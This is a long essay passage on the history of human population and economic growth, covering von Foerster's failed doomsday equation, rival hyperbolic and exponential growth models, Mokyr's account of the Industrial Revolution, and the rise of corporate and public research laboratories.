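The final date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the fit could not identify the exact day. The paper's title still named Friday, 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the choice was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

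| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The forecast was off by only 6 percent after thirty years because two errors cancelled out. In the 1960s population grew by 2 percent a year, compared with about 1.6 percent on the curve. In the 1980s it grew by 1.8 percent a year, compared with about 2.4 percent on the curve. The growth rate stopped rising in the late 1960s, but the earlier surplus kept total population above the curve until the mid-1990s, so the total alone would not have revealed the end of the acceleration for about 25 years.

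On 13 November 2026 the world had about 8.3 billion people. The formula fails even if its final date is moved to 2032, the end of its stated margin of error. With the other constants unchanged, it still gives about 15 billion people for 2020, nearly twice the real number. It failed mainly because women now have a little over two children on average, compared with about five in the early 1960s. Cohen's explanation was that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

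Von Foerster may not have believed the forecast. In 2026 *Science* published Javier Birchenall's reflection on the paper, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark", which covers its early successes and its failure. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, objected that Birchenall had missed the joke. Rocha had talked to von Foerster about the paper, and took its point to be that past data cannot predict a system that adapts and regulates itself. The original text partly supports this reading. Von Foerster and his coauthors ran the curve backwards to a lone "Adam" some 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They also discussed a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, which would have to bring families down to just over two children. They expected it to be extraordinarily difficult to set up.

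Families have since shrunk to about that size without any such worldwide mechanism. Some governments, above all China's, pushed hard for smaller families, but much of the change came from couples making their own family decisions without regard to the world's population.

### Three ways to draw the curve

The failure of one equation does not settle how growth changed over the longer record. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, the economist Hanson (1998) divided the record into a few eras, each with a steady growth rate. Roodman fitted a single super-exponential process with random shocks. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko (2025) found true hyperbolic growth only between about 1700 and 2000.

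| | Before about 1700 | Since then | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson (output) | Two slow exponential eras, hunting and farming | A third era, industry | Perhaps an era with doublings in days, within a century |
| Roodman (output) | One accelerating process | The same process | Infinite output, most likely around 2047 |
| Yakovenko (population) | Exponential until 3000 BC, then somewhat faster | A hyperbola until about 2000 | A peak in 2030, then decline |

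In Hanson's account, each era multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Such a history can look like continuous acceleration even if each part of the economy grows at a constant rate. Suppose farming produces 1,000 units and grows by 0.1 percent a year, while a new industrial sector produces 1 unit and grows by 3 percent. The growth rate of the total starts at 0.1 percent and reaches 0.15 percent after one century, 0.8 percent after two and 2.5 percent after three, then levels off just below 3 percent. Someone with data for only those three centuries might well fit a hyperbola to the data.

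Hanson bases his forecast of a new era on just two earlier transitions, and he writes in the abstract that the pattern only "weakly suggests" it. The prehistoric data are also unreliable. Hanson replaced some of DeLong's figures with newer ones, including an estimate of half a million people for the period between a million and half a million years ago. That estimate is based on a 1984 article, but when Roodman multiplied the land area by the population density given in the article, he got 9.65 million.

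Roodman's own equation makes the growth rate of output depend on the level of output, y:

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shocks

The constant s stands for investment, and δ stands for gradual wear or improvement. B measures the feedback, and any value above zero makes growth super-exponential. Using data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, doubling output raises the feedback part of the growth rate by nearly half. The shocks allow for alternative histories, such as one in which an epidemic delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. Most of the real observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions.

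The model is much less believable as a forecast. It puts the chance that output never becomes infinite at about 1 in 10^69, which shows how much it leaves out. The median date for infinite output ranges from 2041 to 2060, depending on the data used. Roodman calls this outcome crazy and notes that it conflicts with physics. He takes it as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. Output could shoot up, or it could collapse if growth destroys a natural resource it depends on.

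Yakovenko plotted one divided by population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line sloping down to zero, where population would be infinite. From about 1800 to 2000 the line is nearly straight, and if extended it reaches zero in 2030, close to von Foerster's date for doomsday. Before 1700 it falls only about a quarter as steeply, and the line fitted to those earlier centuries reaches zero in 3130. Von Foerster and colleagues had written that Elizabeth I could have predicted the date of doomsday to within 110 years, but on Yakovenko's fit, the data up to her time would have given a date more than a thousand years too late.

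The evidence for the earliest phase is weaker. The abstract gives a growth time (the time in which population multiplies by about 2.7) of 2,080 years, but the text gives 2,800. The other constants in the text agree with 2,800, so the abstract probably has two digits swapped. The figures before 1800 also come from HYDE, which Roodman avoided because it fills the gaps between older estimates by interpolation. That interpolation may partly explain why the data fit a smooth exponential.

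Yakovenko expects population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, which already looks wrong. The World Bank count for 2023 was 8.06 billion, only 170 million below that peak, and the world was adding about 70 million people a year. In the United Nations projections of 2024, population passes 8.23 billion around 2025 and peaks only in the mid-2080s, at about 10.3 billion. Yakovenko answers that a delay of a decade or two would be tiny on the scale of human history. That is a fair defense of the claim that hyperbolic growth has ended, which is clear in the data, but not of the forecast that population will fall to 5.8 billion by 2062, which follows from the choice of a symmetrical curve.

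### How much the early figures can support

Ben Garfinkel challenged the hyperbolic reading in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also looked at archaeological data sets that economists had not used, and found the best-grounded ones at least weakly in tension with a hyperbola. A one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fitted the evidence at least as well as a hyperbola did.

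The evidence for early acceleration depends heavily on the estimate of world population in the year 1. In Kremer's data, which put it at 170 million, population grew by 0.037 percent a year in the ten thousand years before that date and by 0.061 percent a year in the fifteen centuries after it. If the population was instead 255 million, which is well within HYDE's margin of error, the earlier rate becomes 0.042 percent and the later one 0.034 percent, which means growth slowed.

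Garfinkel also had two objections to Kremer's model. It may no longer predict hyperbolic growth when one of its main parameters is updated with more recent data, and it probably exaggerates how much of premodern growth came from innovation. The alternative Garfinkel found most likely was that each era had a rough ceiling on how fast it could grow, and that growth below that ceiling followed no simple pattern.

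One commenter under the post agreed that the figures for the year 1 were too poor to use, but argued that the data since 1500 still show growth speeding up over several centuries and that three separate exponentials fit them badly. The commenter added that a model with abrupt changes has more constants to adjust, so it should be preferred only if it fits better. Another commenter answered that the sudden changes have concrete explanations, such as the shift from gathering food to growing it, while explanations of continuous acceleration rely on abstractions like "knowledge" and "capital".

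In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman pointed out that much of the criticism concerned growth rates exactly proportional to size (B = 1), while any B above zero still leads to a singularity, though along a different path. Roodman also conceded that the model, when fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as that of 1820, and that growth may well have sped up in episodes. A series of ever faster eras, each shorter than the last, could also end in a singularity.

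### Lists of milestones

Some writers look for acceleration in the timing of major events rather than in population or output. In 1947 François Meyer proposed a law of acceleration based on four upswings in human development, which he dated to 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and 1750. The gaps between them shrink from about 3,950 years to 1,650 and then 650.

An obvious objection is that people remember recent events better. Suppose important inventions had always arrived at a steady rate, but an invention's chance of making the list was inversely proportional to its age. The list would then have as many entries from between 1,000 and 10,000 years ago as from between 100 and 1,000 years ago, and the gaps between entries would shrink towards the present as they would before a singularity. Meyer's dates come fairly close to this pattern. They fall about 6,400, 2,500, 850 and 200 years before 1947,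 each roughly a quarter to two fifths as far back as the one before.

If forgetting produces the pattern, the gaps between events should shrink towards whatever year the list-maker lives in, so a Roman's list would have pointed to a singularity in Roman times. Real acceleration should point to about the same date no matter who makes the list. Four dates from one author aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Population totals and measurements of the cutting edges of stone tools are less exposed to this problem, since they don't depend on anyone's view of which events were important.

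### Findings that do not depend on the curve

No plausible error in the data could account for the large increase in population growth. Even if the population estimate for 10,000 BC is wrong by a factor of two and the one for 1700 by a quarter, average growth between those dates was still between about 0.035 and 0.05 percent a year, compared with nearly 1.9 percent between 1950 and 1990. Population therefore cannot have grown exponentially at a constant rate throughout history.

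The rise was also gradual. In Kremer's figures, population growth increased from 0.3 percent a year in the early eighteenth century to 0.6 percent in the early nineteenth and 2 percent in the 1960s, and the data are fairly good for most of this period. Hanson can interpret this as a slow transition from farming to industry and Yakovenko as hyperbolic growth, but both have to accept that growth sped up for more than two centuries.

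The evidence for the period between the first farmers and about 1500 is too weak to show whether growth was accelerating, steady or irregular. Anyone extending an ancient trend into the future has only about three centuries of good measurements to rely on, and population growth has already stopped accelerating. Growth in income per person in the United States has not accelerated over the long run either. It has averaged about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, even though population growth there fell from 2.9 percent a year to 0.7.

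## How invention became systematic

Steady growth of 1 or 2 percent a year in income per person is recent. English incomes less than doubled between 1300 and 1700, although those centuries brought the printing press, the compound microscope and much better maps. Italy, Sweden and Holland each grew faster for a time before 1800, but their faster growth didn't last. Britain's growth continued, and other countries followed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025), the scientific background to that year's Nobel prize in economics, sets out an explanation by the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who received half of the prize. Mokyr argues that the earlier inventions led to few further ones because hardly anyone knew why they worked.

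The history of particular techniques is better evidence of whether invention stalled than flat incomes are, because in Kremer's population loop incomes stay flat even while technology improves. China led Europe in technology until the fourteenth century, with advances in ploughs, blast furnaces and paper-making. Chinese innovation then slowed, and clockmaking and shipbuilding went backwards.

### Knowing how without knowing why

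Mokyr divides useful knowledge into two kinds. Propositional knowledge is about how nature behaves, such as the fact that oxygen removes carbon from molten iron, and it helps explain why things work. Prescriptive knowledge consists of instructions for doing something, such as a steelmaker's procedure. Propositional knowledge includes science, but also craftsmen's observations and even theories that later proved false. A technique can work even when people have very little propositional knowledge about it. In the eighteenth century the naval surgeon James Lind recommended citrus fruit against scurvy, and it worked, although nobody yet knew about vitamin C.

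People who don't know why a technique works can still improve it by trial and error, but they have little idea which changes to try or where else the technique might be useful. They also can't tell which projects are hopeless, which is why some people wasted money trying to build perpetual-motion machines or make gold. Mokyr calls a radical new idea, such as the windmill or the mechanical clock, a macroinvention, and the small improvements that follow it microinventions. In his account, macroinventions before the Industrial Revolution came only now and then, and the improvements to each soon ran out.

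In the 1840s the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer women died after childbirth if doctors washed their hands. He could not explain why, and many doctors took offence at the idea that they carried disease to their patients. Interest in hand-washing revived only in the 1860s, after the work of Louis Pasteur and the surgeon Joseph Lister, and it became standard practice by the late 1870s. The Nobel Prize's popular account, *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), suggests that hand-washing might have caught on sooner if Semmelweis had been able to prove that bacteria existed. That seems likely, though the doctors' pride would still have been an obstacle.

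Pasteur and Lister also had better instruments. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) pointed out that Lister's father had designed a microscope lens in 1830 that corrected the blur and false colours of earlier ones, so that researchers could see bacteria clearly. The improved microscope helped to produce germ theory, which changed what doctors did. A later tool, X-ray crystallography, helped to reveal the structure of DNA and has led to more than twenty Nobel prizes.

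Mokyr described this as a positive feedback loop between the two kinds of knowledge, one that "possibly diverges". Historical cases like these can show that the feedback exists, but not whether it is strong enough to make growth accelerate.

Mokyr adds two further conditions. First, somebody has to be able to build the new device. Most of the machines Leonardo da Vinci sketched were not built in his lifetime, partly because few craftsmen could have made them. Second, society has to let the device replace older ways of working. In 1561 the city council of Nuremberg, under the influence of a craft guild, acted against a coppersmith who had improved the lathe. Mokyr thinks the British Parliament made it harder to block inventions in this way, because interest groups could bargain there under known rules.

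The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half of the prize for a 1992 model of this kind of replacement, known as creative destruction. In their model, a firm with the best product earns monopoly profits until a rival invents a better one. Firms do research in the hope of earning those profits. But the more research everyone does, the sooner each winner is replaced, which makes winning less valuable and discourages further research. The two effects balance at some level of research, so the economy can grow steadily even though individual firms keep failing.

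### From Bacon's programme to measured trials

The English philosopher Francis Bacon argued in the early seventeenth century that people should study nature systematically and use what they learned to improve human life. He cited the compass, gunpowder, silk and printing as evidence that there was more to find. In *Innovation as economic history*, a critical review of Mokyr's work, Nuvolari (2026) writes that Mokyr treats Bacon's programme as the origin of the "Industrial Enlightenment", the effort to apply systematic inquiry to farming, mining and manufacture.

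Bacon had a programme but no organisation to carry it out. The Royal Society in London received its charter in 1662, and the French Academy of Sciences followed in 1666. The number of scientific societies and journals in Europe rose markedly over the next century. Members reported experiments in enough detail for others to repeat them, so a result no longer depended on one person's word. Some people objected to doing philosophy this way, including Thomas Hobbes, who defended pure deduction against Robert Boyle's experiments.

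Printed descriptions of the trades reduced what Mokyr calls access costs, the time and money it takes to find out what others already know. The best-known example is the French *Encyclopédie*, which Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert began publishing in 1751. Its engraved plates showed readers the tools and processes of workshops they would never have entered. Nuvolari cites a study by Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer, who used subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie* to measure how many highly educated people lived in each part of France and found that their number mattered for later growth. Subscriptions were also a sign of wealth, so they are only a rough measure of knowledge.

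Ralf Meisenzahl and Mokyr used biographical dictionaries to compile a database of 759 British inventors and engineers born before 1830, and it offers evidence that this culture reached the workshop. More than half belonged to a scientific or technical society or published in its journals. The share was about two thirds among engineers but only 10 percent in textiles. The overall figure is probably too high for inventors in general, because men who published papers were more likely to get into a biographical dictionary. The low figure for textiles is harder to dismiss, and it is a problem for Mokyr's argument because cotton was the leading industry of the time.

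The engineer John Smeaton is the best example of the new method. To improve waterwheels, he built scale models, measured their output and worked out which design did best under which conditions. He cared more about which wheel performed best than about why. His method was still a large change from trial and error, because it produced numbers that other engineers could use without repeating his tests.

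### The steam engine

The steam engine began with Evangelista Torricelli's discovery in 1643 that the atmosphere has pressure. Otto von Guericke then built the first vacuum pump, and Denis Papin made a small model of a steam engine. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 applied the principle to pumping water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder below a piston, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. Propositional knowledge contributed to a technique in this case, although historians disagree about how much of the science Newcomen, an ironmonger, had heard of.

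For half a century, engineers built such engines mostly by habit. Smeaton designed one for London's water supply in 1767, was disappointed with it, and set up an experimental engine at his home near Leeds. According to *Smeaton vs Watt* (Masterton, 2024), he made 130 tests on it, changing one factor at a time, such as the load on the piston, the timing of the valves, the shape of the water nozzle or the type of coal. He also gathered figures on fifteen existing engines. *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* gives their average "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot on a bushel of coal. The other figures below come from later trials and Grace's Guide's *Long Benton Colliery*.

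| Engine | Duty (millions) |
|---|---|
| Old engine at Long Benton colliery | 4.6 |
| Average of fifteen engines at Newcastle, 1769 | 5.6 |
| Smeaton's new engine at Long Benton | 9.1 to 9.5 |
| Two of James Watt's engines, about 1778 | 18 to 18.5 |

Smeaton's engine was about twice as good as the one it replaced, nearly 70 percent better than the Newcastle average, and 25 percent better than any earlier engine. Yet he had hardly invented anything, and the *Treatise* attributes the gain to better proportions between the existing parts. Prescriptive knowledge had improved through measurement, with little new theory.

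Adjusting those parts could not remove the main waste, however, which came from cooling the cylinder with cold water at every stroke and reheating it with the next charge of steam. Watt kept the cylinder hot by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, a design he patented in 1769. Masterton describes the result as three times as efficient as Smeaton's engine, but in Smeaton's own trials, two Watt engines were only about twice as efficient. A factor of three fits a comparison with ordinary engines of the time.

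Watt at first used the chemist Joseph Black's measurement of latent heat, the heat that steam gives up when it turns back into water. He later denied that Black's theory had suggested the separate condenser, but said that Black's example in reasoning and experiment had helped. Watt also depended on craftsmen, including a Liverpool clockmaker who supplied some of his tools and lathes. When asked what chiefly held up the building of engines, he answered that "it is always smith-work". *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) uses this remark as evidence of how much metalworking skill mattered.

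Work on steam engines then led to new science. In the early nineteenth century engineers argued over whether high-pressure engines used less fuel than low-pressure ones, and Watt had refused to believe that high-pressure engines could work at all. The French engineer Sadi Carnot took up the general question of how much work a given amount of heat can yield, and his answer of 1824 became a foundation of thermodynamics. By the 1890s engineers were using this theory to design engines, and Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's ideas when he planned the diesel engine.

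### The threshing machine

Threshing separates grain from the rest of the harvested plant, and for thousands of years people did it by hand or with animals. Watermills already ground flour and sawed timber in the Middle Ages, so a threshing machine was not a difficult idea. One appears in English royal documents as early as 1636. Jason Crawford of Roots of Progress asks why such machines became common only in the nineteenth century.

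Threshing was hard to mechanize partly because it needs more delicacy than grinding or sawing. When inventors seriously tried to build threshers in the eighteenth century, some machines bruised the grain, some broke off whole ears, and others fell apart. A reliable one needed precise parts, but wood was too soft to hold its shape, metal was expensive, and there were no machine tools to cut it accurately. Few craftsmen could do the work. A writer in 1800 reported that one workman, named Stevenson, had built nearly all the threshing machines in England.

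An inventor with a good design still had to sell it. Poor roads made it risky to ship a finely adjusted machine, and inventors had few ways to raise money for a factory. Some eighteenth-century inventors therefore advertised only plans or parts and left customers to find their own workmen. In the early 1800s, machine shops set up to build steam engines also began to make threshers, and from the middle of the century railways could carry the threshers across the country. Tools and skills developed for one invention thus became available for another, without any new scientific theory.

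Crawford lists so many missing conditions that it is hard to say how much each one mattered. Railways, for example, cannot have been essential everywhere. Farm workers rioted against threshing machines in the early 1830s, when England had hardly any railways, so many farms must already have had machines. The threshing machine's delay matters more for Mokyr's theory, because farmers knew why threshing worked, and yet a lack of makers, materials and money held the machine back for over a century.

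In *Not an Ordinary Tipping Point*, the archaeologist van der Leeuw (2019) similarly argues that in earlier societies an invention spread only if people had a use for it and enough spare energy and materials to produce it. Fossil fuels greatly loosened the limit on energy and materials from about 1800.

### Rival explanations of the British take-off

The main rival account of why industry took off in Britain centres on fossil fuel. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that British labour was expensive and British coal cheap, so machines that replaced workers with fuel paid for themselves there before they did elsewhere. On this view, French inventors were just as able but had less reason to develop such machines. Allen supports the argument with figures on wages, fuel prices and the running costs of key machines in different countries.

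The argument depends on how much work employers got for the wages they paid. If an English worker earned 50% more than a French worker but also produced 50% more, replacing the English worker would save no more money per unit of output than replacing the French one. Kelly and colleagues argue that English workers were more productive, and that French wages were no lower after adjusting for this. Highly skilled workers were cheaper in England. Other historians have disputed Allen's wage figures, and Allen has defended them. Better records of pay and output for the same jobs in both countries would do a lot to settle the matter.

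Kelly and colleagues also compared 41 English counties to see which had many textile workers in 1831. They estimated each county's skills around 1790 by counting the men aged 60 and over in the 1851 census who were mechanics, toolmakers or similar craftsmen. Skills, wages in the 1760s and access to markets explained about 70 percent of the differences between counties. A county with 10 percent more skilled men had a textile share about 21 percent higher, while one with 10 percent higher wages had a share about 44 percent lower. Literacy, banks and closeness to coal explained almost nothing.

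The mills might explain the skills if skilled men had moved to where the mills were. To check this, Kelly and colleagues predicted later skills from the cost of a watchmaker's apprenticeship in the mid-eighteenth century, before most of the mills existed, and the result held. Skills and low wages also did little to explain where trades were located if their technology was not changing, as in shoemaking. Mokyr, Sarid and van der Beek (2021), in *The Wheels of Change*, reached a similar conclusion about millwrights, the craftsmen who built waterwheels and their gearing, and traced their skills to places that already had watermills in 1086.

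This is good evidence about where in England the industry went, but weaker evidence against Allen. Inventors could have developed the machines because British wages were high by European standards, and mill owners could then have installed them in the English counties where wages were lowest. Early textile mills also used little steam, so being near coal probably mattered little to them. Coal also had an indirect effect, because centuries of cheap heat had helped build up the metal trades in which the skilled men learned their work. Later research by Joachim Voth and others found that labour shortages and local skills together sped up the adoption of machines, which suggests that Allen and Mokyr may each be describing part of the same process.

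Deirdre McCloskey attributes the change to a shift in attitudes. She argues that once society granted dignity to ordinary people who traded and invented, more of them had a reason to try something new. Mokyr also gives culture a large role, but he focuses mainly on beliefs about nature and whether people can use knowledge to master it. Respect for merchants and inventors could also have been a result of their success, so to test McCloskey's view, historians would need to show that it rose before the new machines made them rich, and rose more in the places that industrialised first.

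Mokyr's cultural argument also has difficulty explaining when and where industrialisation began. By his own counts of societies and journals, Britain was not unusually committed to the Enlightenment, which was also strong in France and the Netherlands. He therefore relies on the skill of Britain's mechanics to explain why it industrialised first, which leaves the new attitude to knowledge to explain why western Europe industrialised.

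Some historians doubt that early industry owed much to science. Donald Cardwell, for example, wrote that the new textile machines contained nothing that "would have puzzled Archimedes". Mokyr largely accepts this for the first inventions, and replies that useful knowledge includes much more than formal science. But if propositional knowledge covers any observation that something works, nearly every invention rests on some of it, and his theory becomes very hard to refute.

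Mokyr's case is stronger for the period after 1800. He mainly claims that growth would have faded, as earlier bursts did, if the store of explanations had not also been growing. By about 1870, science was influencing almost every branch of industry. If Mokyr is right, trades with close links to science should have kept improving for longer than trades without them, other things being equal. Comparing trades systematically would test this better than collecting more examples of inventors who knew scientists. Some existing evidence supports the claim. Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda found that the makers of new machine tools used methods of exact measurement first developed for navigation and astronomy, so even a trade that looked purely practical had benefited from science.

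The Conversable Economist (2025), an economics blog, objected that the Nobel committee claimed too much when it honoured the laureates for "having explained innovation-driven economic growth". Nobody can name policies that would reliably raise a country's growth rate by even half a percentage point. An explanation of past growth can be correct without identifying such policies, but our inability to name them suggests that much about growth remains unknown.

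### Whether a take-off was bound to happen

Crawford argues that the take-off resulted from centuries of growth in knowledge, skills, markets and transport, each of which helped the others grow. Such growth is slow for a long time before it becomes fast. He adds that progress is not automatic and can reverse. On this view, the Industrial Revolution was the next stage of a very long trend, but the figures from before 1500 are too poor to confirm that trend.

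Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, takes nearly the opposite view, that the take-off was late, unique and unlikely. Naudé borrows a model that the physicist Brandon Carter used to explain why intelligent life appeared so late in the Earth's history. If an outcome needs several steps, each very improbable in any given century, the chance that all of them are complete grows in proportion to the elapsed time raised to the power of the number of steps. With six steps, doubling the time makes the outcome 64 times as likely, so if it happens at all, it will probably happen near the end of the time available. Naudé counts at least six steps to industry, including a large population, better skills, smaller families with more schooling, suitable institutions, a culture of applying science, and cheap energy.

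The model treats the steps as independent chance events, but some make others more likely, as population and technology do in Kremer's loop. Naudé thinks the last step was complete by 1700, but English families began to shrink only in the late nineteenth century. The 1700 date comes from fitting a curve to estimates of world output. Before 1700, those estimates exist only for the years 1, 1000, 1500 and 1600, so the date cannot be precise.

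The output figures don't support an exponent of 6 either. When Naudé fitted the model to them, the exponent came out at 0.6. Naudé then assumed the exponent was 6 and calculated a new series for the years before 1700. The new series may be a useful illustration, but it can't be evidence for an exponent of 6 because it was calculated from that assumption.

Naudé also cites Daniel Mills and colleagues, who criticise Carter's original model. They argue that intelligent life may have come late because the Earth only recently became suitable for it, rather than because the steps were improbable. The same could be true of industry. Once Europe had enough people, printed books, trade and skilled metalworkers, the remaining steps may have been fairly easy. Kelly and colleagues take a middle position, describing British industrialisation as "lengthy and historically contingent", with practical and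 theoretical knowledge growing side by side for centuries.

An event can depend on luck in any one century and still be very likely in the long run. If the world had a 5 percent chance of a take-off in each century, the chance of at least one would be 64 percent within twenty centuries and 92 percent within fifty. But nobody could have predicted which century it would be. The real odds are unknown, and they presumably rose as populations grew and knowledge accumulated.

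People began to farm independently in several parts of the world, which is strong evidence that the invention of farming did not depend on a single accident. Industry has only one clear origin, in Britain, but that doesn't show that it was a rare accident. British machines and mechanics reached other countries within a few decades, too soon for anyone else to have industrialized independently.

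## How research became an industry

John Smeaton made his 130 engine trials at home while working as a consulting engineer. A century later, German dye companies employed chemists solely to run trials. In *The Nineteenth Century*, the British philosopher Alfred North Whitehead (1925) called this change "the invention of the method of invention" and considered it the greatest invention of that century.

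Whitehead noted that writing had taken about a thousand years to develop and the steam engine about a hundred. Nobody was waiting for the next technology when writing became common, but people in the nineteenth century learned to expect one. He thought that a scientific idea was still a long way from being an invention, and that the new method turned one into the other through a "disciplined attack upon one difficulty after another". MIT Technology Review's *Reinventing Invention* (2004) applied his remark to Thomas Edison and to corporate laboratories. Whitehead himself gave most of the credit to Germany's technical schools and universities, where progress no longer had to wait for the occasional genius.

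Inside a company, the method had four parts. The firm paid people solely to look for new products and processes. It divided the work, so that one chemist might make compounds while another tested them on cloth. It searched through whole families of possibilities. Smeaton had already searched systematically on a small scale. Finally, the firm set the research budget partly by what earlier research had earned. This budgeting turned research into a feedback loop, because each success could pay for a larger search.

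### The German dye laboratories

The synthetic dye industry began with an accident in 1856, when William Perkin, an eighteen-year-old student in London, tried to make the malaria drug quinine from a coal-tar chemical and got a purple dye instead. The German Chemical Society's *150th Anniversary of Mauve* traces a range of later dyes, drugs and polymers to this discovery.

Luck soon mattered less. By 1878 German firms were racing to develop azo dyes, which chemists make by joining a chemical from one group to a chemical from another. A hundred chemicals in each group give 10,000 possible dyes, and a firm with enough chemists could work through them. The German patent law of 1877 gave firms a reason to do so. According to ICIS's *Germany beat the British to dominate dyes* (2008), the dye makers had lobbied for a clause that allowed patents on chemical processes but not on the products. The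 clause let them keep copying other people's dyes, but it also led them to hire chemists to find new dyes and new ways of making them.

Homburg (1992), in *The emergence of research laboratories in the dyestuffs industry, 1870–1900*, dates the first research organisations in the larger German dye firms to between 1877 and 1883. University-trained chemists had worked in industry since the start of the century, but nearly always as managers, works chemists or analysts. Counts of chemists can therefore overstate the number of researchers. Hoechst's 25 chemists in 1880, for example, included those who worked in production. Homburg considers the decisive step to be the creation of a hierarchy within research, in which some chemists directed the work of others.

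Bayer followed a little later. In 1883 its chairman wanted gifted young chemists to "make inventions", according to Bayer's *Carl Duisberg*, and his recruits included Duisberg, who later ran the company. By 1889 Bayer had 54 chemists and too little room for them. *The Bayer Story* (Verg, Plumpe and Schultheis, 1988), a history the company commissioned, describes a main laboratory of three small rooms for six chemists and their assistants, one of the rooms being a covered passage to the factory. Duisberg persuaded the management to spend more than half a million marks on a new building by arguing that it would soon earn the money back. Each chemist got a cubicle with gas, water, compressed air and 180 chemicals. The cubicles were grouped in large open rooms, because Duisberg had learned in the cramped old laboratory how much chemists gained from talking to each other. He had little time left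 for his own experiments, and said that he pushed his ideas under the other chemists like cuckoos' eggs for them to hatch.

Inventors at Bayer were entitled to a 3 percent royalty, which brought some of them up to 50,000 marks a year. A new research chemist at the firm's Leverkusen works earned about £100 (some 2,000 marks) in the first year, according to a visitor's account reproduced by Fordham University.

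Dye sales paid for the chemists, and dye-making left by-products for them to work on. Bayer's first drug, the fever remedy phenacetin, came from one of these in 1888, and aspirin followed in 1899. By 1913 the company needed a larger laboratory. In the 1980s, according to Verg and colleagues, 7.5 percent of Bayer's staff worked in research, and products it had developed itself brought in about 40 percent of its sales.

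### Edison at Menlo Park

Edison opened his laboratory in Menlo Park, New Jersey, in 1876, largely with money from his telegraph inventions. He promised a minor invention every ten days and a big one every six months or so. His staff grew from a handful of assistants to more than sixty people by 1880, including machinists, glassblowers, chemists and a mathematician. The laboratory produced a much better telephone transmitter and the phonograph in 1877, and a practical light bulb in 1879.

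Western Union, the telegraph company, bought Edison's transmitter for $100,000. Edison asked to be paid in seventeen yearly installments because he expected to spend all the money on experiments if he got it at once. In 1878, investors put up $50,000 for his work on electric light, a year before he had a working lamp. They invested because of his record, so past results could finance new research before it had earned anything. The workshop also made equipment for further research, such as the improved vacuum pumps that kept lamp filaments from burning up.

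This loop depended on Edison, and it stopped at Menlo Park when he moved his work to New York in the early 1880s. Homburg points out that Edison controlled the laboratory personally and that it never belonged to his electric light company or to that company's successor, General Electric. General Electric's own research laboratory did not grow out of Menlo Park, although people often describe the corporate laboratory as its direct descendant.

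### General Electric and Bell Labs

General Electric founded its laboratory in Schenectady, New York, in 1900. Its basic lamp patents had expired, and European inventors were developing better lamps. The chemist Willis Whitney started it in a barn and had a staff of about a hundred by 1906. Around 1910 William Coolidge found a way to make brittle tungsten flexible enough to draw into filaments. In 1913 Irving Langmuir filled the bulb with an inert gas, which let the filament run hotter without evaporating so quickly. The patents on these improvements protected the lamp profits that paid for the laboratory. Coolidge also used tungsten in a far more reliable X-ray tube, which helped doctors and physicists well beyond the company do their own research.

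Bell Telephone Laboratories, or Bell Labs, was much bigger from the start. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, created it in 1925 out of existing engineering departments, with about 3,600 staff. Telephone customers paid for it, because AT&T could count research among the costs covered by its regulated charges. Bell Labs' budget therefore depended much less on the success of any single project than Bayer's did, so the laboratory could wait longer for results.

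The transistor took more than a decade to develop. In the mid-1930s Mervin Kelly, the director of research, told the physicist William Shockley that he wanted electronic switches to replace the mechanical relays in telephone exchanges. In 1945 Shockley designed an amplifier in which an electric field would control the current through a piece of semiconductor, but it didn't work. John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were blocking the field, and he and Walter Brattain began to study surfaces. In December 1947 one of their experiments produced an amplifier that worked by a different mechanism from the one Shockley had planned.

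Publicly funded wartime work on radar had helped AT&T invent the transistor by giving physicists much purer germanium and silicon. Most of the gains then went to other firms. Under pressure from an antitrust suit, AT&T licensed the transistor widely from 1952, for an advance of $25,000. It was mostly other companies that later put transistors on chips and used computers to design better chips. The feedback was strong for the economy as a whole but much weaker for AT&T, which had paid for the research.

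### Public money for basic research

Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had directed American weapons research during the war, cited this kind of leakage to argue for public funding. In his report *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945), he reasoned that new products and new weapons ultimately depend on new basic knowledge. He argued that companies would not pay for enough of it because they need results they can sell, so the government should pay, and scientists, mostly in universities, should choose the topics. As Roots of Progress notes, Bush justified the cost by national prosperity and security.

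Congress took five years to create the National Science Foundation, which had only $3.5 million to spend in 1952. By then the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health had taken over much of the government's funding of research. By the mid-1960s the federal government paid for about two thirds of American research and development, most of it for defence and space.

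Here the feedback loop depended on political decisions. Radar, penicillin and the atomic bomb had convinced Congress that science was worth paying for. Research grants also supported graduate students, many of whom became researchers, so the programme trained some of its own future workforce. But a discovery brings its funders no direct revenue, and legislators can cut a productive programme or keep funding an unproductive one.

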